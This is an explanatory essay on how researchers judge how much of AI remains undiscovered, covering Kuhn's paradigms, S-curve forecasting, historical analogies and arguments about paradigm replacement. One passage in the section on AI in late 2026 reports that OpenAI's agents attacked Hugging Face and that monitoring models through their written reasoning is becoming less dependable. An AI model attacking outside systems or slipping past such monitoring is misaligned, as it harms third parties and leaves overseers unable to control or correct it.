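# How researchers judge how much of AI remains undiscovered

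## What it means to say that much of AI is undiscovered

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. It took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. Since about 2012 its dominant method has been deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on data. A neural network is a web of simple computing units whose connections change in strength during training.

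Researchers, including some who build the most capable systems, often say that the field is young and that most of it is still undiscovered. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called the science of deep learning "still nascent". Ilya Sutskever, who held the same post before co-founding the company Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that AI was leaving an "age of scaling" and returning to fundamental research. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping broadly the same methods. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sutskever expected scaling to keep bringing improvements but thought that "something important" would still be missing.

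### Distance, methods and understanding

Pachocki means that nobody can explain in any depth why current methods work, while Sutskever means that useful methods remain to be found. Others who call AI young mean that it is far from a goal, usually human-level AI, which is roughly AI that can do what people can do. Several times in AI, some of these claims have been true while others were false. They are easy to confuse because a new science is often short of results, methods and explanations all at once.

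Chess is the clearest example of how a program can reach its goal while much of AI remains undiscovered. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, one of the best players in history, over six games. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) describes how it evaluated 100 to 200 million positions a second and used rules of thumb to decide which lines of play to examine more closely. Its builders knew how it worked, but their work proved very hard to transfer to any other task. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented twenty years later.

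In Go, the machine also reached the goal when AlphaGo, a deep-learning system, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but its choice of moves lay in huge tables of connection strengths that no one could read as reasons. *Ten years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general example of success without explanation. Classical statistics predicts that as a model gains adjustable parameters, its error on new data will fall and then rise, because a large model starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. In deep networks, the error often falls, rises, and then falls again as the model keeps growing. This "double descent" had no widely accepted explanation when Chawla and colleagues wrote, but it gave engineers a practical reason to build very large models, which they did.

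In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write common sense into a machine as explicit rules. By 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Cyc held 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules. Anyone could read a rule and see what it did, but the system was nowhere near general intelligence.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a run of record scores is progress toward some goal but may not improve understanding.

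### Paradigms and the stage before them

The vocabulary of "young" and "mature" sciences owes much to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. His central term, "paradigm", refers to the shared methods, assumptions and model problems that guide research in a field for a time. A paradigm starts with an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was such an achievement for the study of light in the eighteenth century.

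Kuhn called research inside a paradigm normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that the comparison is about familiarity. Someone doing a crossword expects that an answer exists and that the usual methods will reach it. If enough troublesome puzzles remain unsolved, researchers may lose confidence in the paradigm and replace it, which is a scientific revolution.

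A field is in its pre-paradigm stage until it has such a consensus. Kuhn's best example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One school took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another treated both as equally fundamental. A third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. The fluid school then tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar persuaded most of the next generation.

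A field can be mature in Kuhn's sense and still have a great deal left to find. Franklin's theory of electricity, for example, became a paradigm even though it never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn also withdrew the idea that early schools have no paradigms. He now thought that early schools have paradigms too, but that only a mature field has the kind that identifies good puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed.

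AI has had four main approaches since 1956. Early researchers favoured symbolic processing, in which programs reason by logic over facts and rules written as symbols. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but funding shrank in the 1970s. In the 1980s came knowledge-based or "expert" systems, which encoded what specialists know about one domain, such as medicine. They sold well until maintenance and special hardware made them too expensive. Statistical machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to examples, then became the leading approach, with methods such as support vector machines that had a firmer theoretical basis than neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt had built a neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but neural networks only became the leading approach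 in 2012. That year a deep network named AlexNet competed in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, and mislabelled 15 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

In the next year's contest almost everyone used neural networks, which closely matches Kuhn's description of how a paradigm wins. Since then, AI has looked fairly mature when judged by how much researchers agree, but not when judged by how much they can explain. Field maturity is the degree to which a field has settled concepts, tested theory and reliable methods, and a field can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

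### A fraction without a denominator

To say that most of AI is undiscovered is to say that researchers have found less than half of what there is to find. One could list their discoveries with some effort, but nobody has a list of everything there is to discover.

Philosophers of science know this difficulty from another direction. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a theory $T_i$ in the light of evidence $E$ and background knowledge $B$:

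$$P(T_i \mid E,B) = \frac{P(T_i \mid B)\,P(E \mid T_i,B)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(T_j \mid B)\,P(E \mid T_j,B)}$$

The sum in the denominator must include every possible theory. The last of these, $T_k$, is what Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls the catchall. It covers all the theories that no one takes seriously, including those no one has thought of yet. Calculating its term would require knowing how probable the evidence is if the truth is something nobody has imagined. Salmon judged this hopeless because it amounts to guessing the future history of science.

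His example comes from optics. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster reviewed the state of the subject and pointed to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain them. The explanation depended on the structure of atoms and came from the physics that replaced classical physics some seventy years later. Brewster could see that the dark lines were an open problem, but he could not have known that explaining them would require quantum mechanics.

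Salmon avoided this problem by comparing known theories instead of seeking absolute values. Dividing the formula for one theory by the formula for another cancels their shared denominator, leaving only a comparison between the two. Similarly, AI researchers can argue from evidence that they know more in 2026 than they did in 1986, or that they understand expert systems better than deep networks. They can't infer from such comparisons what share of the whole subject they know.

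Kuhn would have gone further and denied that there is a whole to discover. He described science as evolving away from primitive beginnings, with no fixed truth ahead from which to measure how much remains. Even if one rejects this view, a scientific revolution changes which questions count as problems, so an honest list of open questions will eventually go out of date.

Claims about the distance to a goal avoid part of this problem, because whoever makes one can name the goal. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI judged that systems able to solve very hard intellectual problems "seem more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". That claim has an end point but no scale, since OpenAI did not say what one per cent of the way consists of. People can at least argue about it. But even reaching 100 per cent would not show how many better methods exist, just as Deep Blue's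 success did not show how many better methods existed for chess.

### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Perhaps the total could be estimated without a list. If discovery or performance were slowing down, one might read off from the slowdown how much is left. The usual model for this is the S-curve, or sigmoid: growth that is slow, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Its standard version, the logistic curve, follows the equation

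$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

where $y$ is the present level, $k$ the initial growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. Without the bracket this would be pure exponential growth. The bracket is the brake, and it depends on how much of the ceiling the curve has used up.

Suppose the level is 1. If the ceiling is 1,000, the bracket equals 0.999, and growth runs at 99.9 per cent of the exponential rate. If the ceiling is 1,000,000, growth runs at 99.9999 per cent of it. One of these worlds has a thousand times as much room as the other, and to tell them apart an observer would have to measure the growth rate to about one part in a thousand, while also knowing $k$ that precisely from somewhere else. The gap opens late:

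| Present level | Growth rate, ceiling 1,000 | Growth rate, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% of exponential | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.95% |

After six doublings, an exponential with no ceiling would reach 64, and the curve with the lower ceiling would reach about 60. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide that difference.

Real processes can be harder to forecast than this, because growth need not slow gradually. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish one ceiling from another. For a new product that spreads by imitation, *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* shows formally that the eventual number of buyers cannot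 be predicted until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak rate of adoption has passed. Sandberg and colleagues also found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast, whatever that date is. For decades, "peak oil" forecasters have predicted an imminent decline in world production, while production rose.

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of four minutes. METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on fifteen leading models and put the turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a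 much smaller squared error than METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so comparing errors in the raw horizon favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model landed far off their curve. METR's chart, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses, was still rising exponentially at its last point in May 2026. This rules out the fitted curve, but there could still be a ceiling somewhere other than where the fit put it. The fit placed the turning point a few months before the end of the data, which is the error Sandberg and colleagues would have predicted.

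A more durable idea in the same paper is that progress may be the product of several S-curves, one for each technology. Ge and colleagues treat the basic language model as one technology and training in step-by-step reasoning as another. They prove that if such curves arrive at even intervals and multiply together, the total keeps growing, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve starts to flatten, and then levels off. Air-speed records behaved somewhat like this, with jets taking over as propellers neared their limit. If this picture is right, the height of the overall ceiling depends on how many more technologies remain to be discovered, which is unknown.

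### AI in late 2026

AI models are already highly capable, whatever their eventual limit. Pachocki writes that they operate computers, work with people and with one another, carry out research projects and have begun to push the boundaries of science. He expects further jumps at least as large within a few years. In the same essay, he writes that training a model to behave well is effective in the average case but brittle outside it. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other rules that they had learned in different settings. OpenAI mainly checks for such behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less dependable as the models improve. He believes that no laboratory has solved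 alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

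## Comparisons with early aircraft, steam engines and AI's own replaced methods

Measurements of AI's growth do not show how far the field can go, so people who think it is young often argue from history. Forecasters call this taking an outside view, which means predicting how a case will go from the outcomes of similar cases while largely ignoring its own details. The similar cases are called the reference class. For AI, people have used other technologies and earlier approaches to AI.

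### The aircraft of 1910

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and later founded robot companies. In surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, he usually gives a date ten or twenty times further off than the next most pessimistic person's. In 2020, he explained his view in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* by comparing AI with heavier-than-air flight.

He compares the AI research that began in 1956 to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that got people into the air, and deep learning to the light, powerful engine that came next. In this comparison, AI in 2020 was like the aircraft of 1910, which flew but were so dangerous that only daredevils used them.

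Aircraft changed war, mail, banking and tourism, and Brooks expects today's kind of AI to have equally large effects. He also expects engineers to replace its underlying methods. No modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or even 1920, and he thinks deep learning will one day look quaint, barely viable and wasteful of energy.

Brooks compares reaching human-level AI to reaching the Moon. A century of improving aeroplanes would never get anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, which use different principles and equations. Nobody knows how difficult the equivalent step in AI will be. For rockets, the difficulty depends on gravity, and if a planet's density stays the same, its surface gravity grows in proportion to its diameter. On an Earth twice as wide, chemical rockets probably could not have put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have worked out whether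 such rockets could reach the Moon from the actual Earth. Brooks concludes that human-level AI will take a very long time and that nobody can say how long.

He says openly that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." An analogy found this way can make a belief easier to understand, but it gives others little reason to share it. Someone who expected human-level AI soon could have picked nuclear fission, which went from a laboratory discovery in December 1938 to a working bomb in July 1945.

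A reader commented under the post that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while the space between current AI and human-level AI should be full of useful technology and "interesting fragments of minds". The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that only a vital force could make the molecules of living things, but chemists went on to make them one after another, with no single leap. Another comment said that useful intermediate stages can mislead people into building longer ladders to the Moon, but can also supply parts for the rocket.

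Developments since 2020 better support the reader's view. The models that Pachocki described in 2026 operate computers and carry out research projects, and they still use artificial neurons of the kind Brooks wrote about. They may fall short of the goal Brooks compared to the Moon, but they have made much of the intermediate progress that his comparison leaves out.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

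Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. In 1765 James Watt thought of the separate condenser, which saved a great deal of fuel. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in 1804. The French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish a general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson revised it into its modern form in about 1850. By then engineers had been building and improving steam engines for well over a century.

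In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no engine working between a hot source at temperature $T_h$ and a cold one at $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, can turn more than this fraction of the heat into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvin), a steam engine can be at most about 19 per cent efficient. Newcomen's engines were less than 1 per cent efficient. An engineer in 1712 who said that most of the improvement was still to come would have been right, but could not have shown it. Thermodynamics later let engineers calculate the limit and so how much improvement remained, but AI has no comparable formula.

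Early steam engines drew partly on science. Newcomen relied on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure, and Watt knew of Joseph Black's experiments on the heat that water absorbs when it boils. Later theory also led to new machines. Rudolf Diesel set out in the 1890s to build an engine that would come closer to Carnot's limit on efficiency.

The comparison between steam engines and AI, like the better-known one between alchemy and AI, is mainly about missing theory. It is good evidence that a technology can advance for generations before anyone explains how it works, but it is little help in judging how much further AI's present methods can go. A theory of deep learning might reveal a limit far above the abilities of today's models or just above them.

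### Designs that lasted

Brooks assumes that engineers will throw out a young technology's basic workings, and business researchers have studied how often that happens. In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback developed a model of how products change as an industry grows. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* divides the model into three phases. In the fluid phase, firms try out many designs. The product is crude, expensive and unreliable, and there is no agreement on what counts as good performance. In the transitional phase, users learn what they want and one design starts to displace the others, becoming the dominant design. In the specific phase, a few large firms sell nearly the same product, compete on price and improve it in small steps. Utterback's examples of dominant designs include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and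 the standard diesel locomotive.

Large changes become rare in the specific phase because they cost too much. Firms have built their factories around the design, so even a small change may force them to alter the rest of the process, often for a slight gain. A better design may well exist that established firms have no reason to build, and Utterback observes that major changes often come from outside the industry. So a long run of small improvements does not show that no large ones remain to be found.

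Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed every empirical study of dominant designs they could find. Researchers disagreed about how long these designs last. In all seven kinds of product that Fernando Suarez and Utterback examined, a dominant design appeared once and lasted as long as people kept buying the product. Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman instead found repeated cycles, in which a breakthrough upsets the old design, rivals compete, and a new design dominates until the next breakthrough.

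Flight fits neither pattern well. According to one study in the review, aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, after which designs became more varied because people used aeroplanes for more purposes. Helicopters did converge on a standard design, with one rotor and two turboshaft engines.

How long a design appears to last depends on how narrowly it is defined. Abernathy dated the internal combustion engine's dominance in cars from 1902 and that of one version, the V-8, from the 1930s. Internal combustion has lasted for more than a century, much longer than the V-8's dominance. Murmann and Frenken point out that all machines are the same when described in little enough detail, and no two are the same when described in enough. Brooks chose to look at aircraft engines, which engineers have reinvented, rather than the fixed wing, which has lasted from 1903 to the present.

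### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

Experts have also made the opposite mistake and thought a science nearly complete when it was not. The standard example is the American physicist Albert Michelson, who gave a speech at the University of Chicago in 1894 titled *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*. He began by warning that it is "never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store. He then said it seemed probable that "most of the grand underlying principles" were firmly established, and that further progress would come chiefly from applying them rigorously. He cited an unnamed eminent physicist for the remark that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place. People often quote Michelson as having announced that physics was finished, which is a stronger claim than he made.

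Michelson's later, blunter statement, that the more important laws and facts of physics "have all been discovered", comes from his 1903 book *Light Waves and Their Uses* (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by A.A. Michelson*). By then physicists had already found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck had introduced the quantum. Einstein's special relativity followed in 1905.

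Michelson was right that precise measurement would lead to discoveries. His examples were the planet Neptune, which astronomers found from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and a new element in the air, which Lord Rayleigh found from small anomalies in the weight of nitrogen. Michelson thought such exceptions would add new laws without overturning the old ones. Yet he had produced one of the most awkward exceptions himself in 1887, when he and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light.

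People who think AI now needs only larger models believe, as Michelson did about physics, that the principles are settled. They could still be right. Geographers who thought in 1900 that they had found all the continents were right, though people rarely quote them.

### When an analogy counts as evidence

An old case is a guide to a new one if the same causes are at work in both. Aeroplanes cannot reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air, and space has none. Brooks names no comparable limit on neural networks. He comes closest in his January 2026 scorecard of predictions, where he calls their artificial neurons "extraordinarily primitive" compared with what is now known about real ones and complains that training them takes vast amounts of data and electricity. These are good reasons to expect something more efficient to replace current networks, as better engines replaced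 those of 1910, but not to think that improved versions could never reach human level.

The comparison with steam engines does better on this test. With both steam engines and AI, engineers could make improvements by trial and error, without a theory, because they could measure how well the machine worked.

It also matters whether someone chose the cases before knowing what they would show. In *Better Future through AI*, Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) likened AI to computing in the 1970s and the World Wide Web in the early 1990s. They predicted four stages: common standards, ease of use, AI that consumers build for themselves, and AI as invisible infrastructure, like plumbing. They thought AI was young because its successes were disconnected and only experts could use them. Their history contains no equivalent of the rocket. They and Brooks called the field young within about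 a year of each other, but chose histories that imply quite different things about what was missing.

A fair comparison must include technologies that failed, because aircraft and steam engines come to mind only after having matured. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) recalls several technologies that were also called young but never matured, or have not yet. Every company that set out to build the Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel in tubes, has closed. Molecular machines were once expected to change everything, and they have not.

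When a reader of that essay suggested that generative AI might be shortening the usual timescales, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". An outside view needs some rule against claiming exceptions, since otherwise everyone would exempt their own case. But the rule is less reliable when the causes of progress differ from those in the past cases. People did all the research in Brooks's historical cases, so the pace of those cases may be a poor guide if AI systems now do some of the research on AI.

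### AI's own replaced methods

Earlier approaches to AI are a closer match for current AI than aircraft are, because they had the same goal and often the same institutions. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) based an argument on these approaches in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, written for the Computing Community Consortium, a committee of the Computing Research Association in the United States.

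Three paradigms came before deep learning: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning. Supporters hailed each as the start of a new age of AI. Each produced important applications, then gave way to something new that built on its insights.

Jensen and colleagues then explain why people rarely see a paradigm shift coming. A dominant paradigm looks final, and the people who made it dominant talk about what it can do rather than its limits, which tend to show up later. Researchers are busy using it, and its successor is often obvious only in hindsight. Jensen and colleagues add that the present paradigm's limits are already appearing, for example in planning and causal reasoning. They conclude that another shift is "virtually inevitable", though they do not claim to know when it will come or what it will be.

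Their explanation of why paradigms look final is convincing, but it doesn't show that another shift is coming. If every paradigm looks final while it lasts, deep learning would look final whether or not it is, so its appearance isn't evidence either way. The case for another shift therefore rests on the three past replacements and on the limits of current models. Findings about such limits go out of date quickly, and the cited planning tests used o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

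The group held roundtables where experts proposed and refined ideas about what might come next. It began with fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, during and shortly after the society's conference in February and March 2025, and then met other AI researchers throughout March. The experts did not vote, and the authors describe the views in the paper as their own. They distinguish their work from that of a separate AAAI panel, which surveyed researchers the same year.

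They required each candidate to be a reasonably unified programme of research, to offer a means as well as an end, and to answer a specific technical problem. It had to be possible but did not have to be likely. Six met these conditions:

- neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logic
- neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware built to imitate nerve tissue
- embodied AI, which learns through a body in the physical world or a realistic simulation
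- multi-agent AI, in which several specialised programs work together
- human-centred AI, which is designed from the start to work with people
- quantum AI, which uses quantum computers for tasks such as search and optimisation

The authors did not require any of the six candidates to be likely, so the list is not a forecast, and they accept that the next paradigm may be one nobody foresees. Some of the six may not replace deep learning. For example, one of the works they cite on multi-agent AI is Anthropic's account of a research system that combines several language models, which is still deep learning in a new arrangement. They also report that engineers have revived techniques from earlier paradigms to improve deep networks.

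The authors, most of whom work at universities, conclude by arguing for public funding of academic research on a range of approaches. They point out that government money supported work on neural networks for decades before anyone could foresee its success. This is a sound argument for funding several approaches, even if another shift is far from certain.

### Putting numbers on replacement

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, gave a rule for this kind of case. Suppose that each paradigm has the same unknown chance $p$ of eventually being replaced, and that before seeing any evidence one considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After three replacements in three cases, the chance that the next paradigm will also be replaced is

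$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^3\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3\,dp} = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = \frac{4}{5}$$

In general, $s$ replacements in $n$ cases give a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. A probability of 4/5 is a weaker claim than "virtually inevitable", and it sets no deadline, so a replacement in the year 2300 would still count.

The count of three out of three has a worse problem. If a field has one dominant paradigm at a time, every earlier one must have been replaced, so a count that includes only former paradigms will always show that 100 per cent were replaced.

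Counting replacements over time avoids this problem. Researchers replaced AI's dominant approach three times between 1956 and 2012, and have not done so in the 14 years since. Three replacements in 70 years is about one every 23 years. If the rate is constant, the chance of another within ten years is $1 - e^{-30/70}$, or about 35 per cent. A constant rate is doubtful, however, because far more people and money go into AI now than in 1970.

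A different reference class changes the answer. In the seven kinds of product that Suarez and Utterback studied, no dominant design was replaced, and Laplace's rule turns zero out of seven into a 1/9 chance of replacement. Adding AI's three cases makes it three out of ten and raises the chance to 1/3. Suarez and Utterback's result also needs careful interpretation, because a design can last as long as its product and still lose to a different kind of product. Typewriters were among the products they studied, and word processors, rather than a better typewriter, drove them out of offices.

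In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last, which needs only one case. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that if his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50 per cent chance that between a quarter and three quarters of its life was already over. For something of age $a$, this gives a 50 per cent chance that the remaining time is between $a/3$ and $3a$. Gott's interval for the Wall was therefore 2⅔ to 24 more years, and the Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

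By 2026, deep learning had been the leading approach for 14 years. Gott's rule therefore gives it a 50 per cent chance of remaining so for between about 5 and 42 more years, and a 95 per cent chance of remaining so for between about four months and 546 years.

The result also depends on when deep learning began, and Murmann and Frenken found the same problem with machines. In 2018 Brooks predicted a "next big thing" after deep learning, and in his 2026 scorecard he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. Jensen and colleagues treat deep learning and large language models as a single paradigm. Brooks also traces the artificial neuron, which both use, to work done between 1943 and 1960.

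| What counts as the approach | Start | Age in 2026 | Years left, with 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mathematical model of a neuron | 1943 | 83 | 28 to 249 |
| Neuron of the modern type | 1960 | 66 | 22 to 198 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | 14 | 5 to 42 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 3 to 27 |
| Language models in wide public use | 2022 | 4 | 1 to 12 |

Gott's rule is also based only on age. For a healthy one-day-old baby, it gives a 50 per cent chance of living between 8 hours and 3 more days. People would reject that estimate because they know how long babies usually live. The rule is meant for an observer who has no such knowledge and arrives at a random time. People ask how long deep learning will last because it is at the height of its success, so they are not observing it at a random time. For comparison, Brooks forecasts that by 2036 there will be several possible replacements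 for today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.

Neural networks complicate any such count because researchers had once discarded them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks, and most of the field worked on other things for years afterwards. Brooks estimates that it took about sixty years of research to get from the idea to today's language models, and that people declared it dead many times along the way. A historian of AI in 1975 would have listed neural networks among the failures. Other methods now counted as replaced may also be out of use only temporarily. Symbolic methods could return, for instance through neuro-symbolic AI.

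### Discarded theories and unimagined ones

Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar inference about scientific theories. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan attacked the idea that a theory's success shows it is roughly true. He listed theories that were successful in their day but that scientists later rejected, including the ether and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat. If so many successful theories were wrong, the argument goes, today's probably are too. Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction.

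One reply is that Laudan's list has the same fault as the list of AI's former paradigms, because he chose theories that had been rejected. Peter Lewis made a version of this point in 2001. To learn how often successful theories are false, one must also count those that survived. Ludwig Fahrbach added in 2011 that scientists have done most of their work since the mid-twentieth century, and that the best theories have been fairly stable since then. On his view, Laudan's examples come mostly from a small, early part of science. That defence is harder to make for AI, because its last change of paradigm was in 2012.

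Another reply is that parts of rejected theories often survive. Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of steam engines while believing that heat was a fluid called caloric, and the limit still held after Clausius and Thomson dropped that idea. Old AI methods have also survived. AlphaGo combined its neural networks with a search through possible moves, a technique that goes back to the symbolic era. The next paradigm, if there is one, may likewise keep much of deep learning.

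Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) shifted the argument from theories to the people who think of them. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right one. Stanford argued that they had repeatedly failed to do so. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity but failed to imagine possibilities that later biologists took seriously. Stanford concluded that scientists today are probably missing serious possibilities too. These past cases support Salmon's catchall, the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has thought of.

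His critics answer that far more people are searching now than in Darwin's time, and with better tools. Stanford replies that grant committees and peer review make modern science more cautious about radical ideas, so having more researchers doesn't necessarily widen the search. Jensen and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, where companies do much of the research and tend to extend what already works.

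AI's most recent surprise, the success of language models, was milder because their key design had been in print since 2017. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would be something people were already working on, and he was right. He wrote that at the start of 2023 he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, and a year later he recognised that it was language models. Foreseeing this only required recognising which known approach would matter, so part of what looks undiscovered in AI may already be in the literature.

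### When nobody can find an alternative

Some philosophers think the failure to find alternatives to a theory can itself be evidence that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) developed this argument in *The No Alternatives Argument* with string theory in mind, a physics theory that nobody can yet test directly. Physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s they trusted it partly because they could find no other explanation for the data, and experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

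Let $T$ be the claim that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all past and future observations. Let $F$ be the fact that scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative and found none. Let $Y$ be the unknown number of alternatives that would fit the data, and $D$ the difficulty of the problem. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Once $Y$ is known, $F$ tells us nothing more about $T$.
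- $D$ and $Y$ are independent.
- A failed search is no more likely when there are more alternatives, and no less likely when the problem is harder.
- The theory is no more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives.
- $Y$ is uncertain, and at least two of its possible values make a real difference both to the search and to the theory's chances.

It follows that $P(T \mid F) > P(T)$. The failed search makes it more likely that few alternatives exist, and if few exist, the theory is more likely to be adequate. The proof holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

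Dawid and colleagues also found the main weakness. A failed search for alternatives is evidence that the problem is too hard for present science, and it may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose alternatives are equally likely to be few or many, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If alternatives are few, the search fails 90 per cent of the time on an easy problem and always on a hard one. If they are many, it fails 10 per cent of the time on an easy problem and 90 per cent of the time on a hard one. Suppose also that the theory has a 60 per cent chance of being adequate if alternatives are few, and a 20 per cent chance if they are many. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 40 to 46 per cent, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 66 per cent.

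Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the argument gives significant support only to someone who starts with implausible beliefs about how many alternatives there are. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that a successful research field makes the necessary beliefs plausible. According to van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, the proof cannot persuade an empiricist who does not already accept that something other than observation can support a theory. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) strengthens the argument by proving a more general version of the theorem that does not need $D$ and $Y$ to be independent.

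The argument concerns theories, but it can be adapted to methods by letting $T$ be the claim that deep learning is enough to reach some stated goal. Supporters of $T$ could then point out that no rival approach has matched deep learning since 2012. This supports $T$ only if people have searched hard for rivals, and by Jensen and colleagues' account most of the field has been busy exploiting deep learning instead. The lack of rivals may also reflect the difficulty of the problem, since neural networks themselves took decades to work well. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often AI researchers in the past failed to find a better method when one existed. Dawid and colleagues tentatively suggest using a field's record in this way to settle disagreements about the number of alternatives. AI's record is short and does not favour the dominant method. In 1990 hardly anyone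 expected neural networks to become the leading approach, although they had been around for more than thirty years.

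## Missing theory as a sign of an immature field

Some researchers judge how far AI has come by how much of what they build anyone can currently explain, rather than by the field's history. On this view, a field is immature if its researchers cannot explain their own machines, even if the machines work well.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field's growing reliance on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

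One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It worked very well, but nobody knew why. Other examples concerned gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's connections to reduce its error. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. In two reported cases, this small difference led to a very different training result.

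A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) wrote that he and Rahimi had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and that they wanted better experiments more than theorems. They thought too many researchers tried things until something beat a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. They wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to find out why a system behaves as it does.

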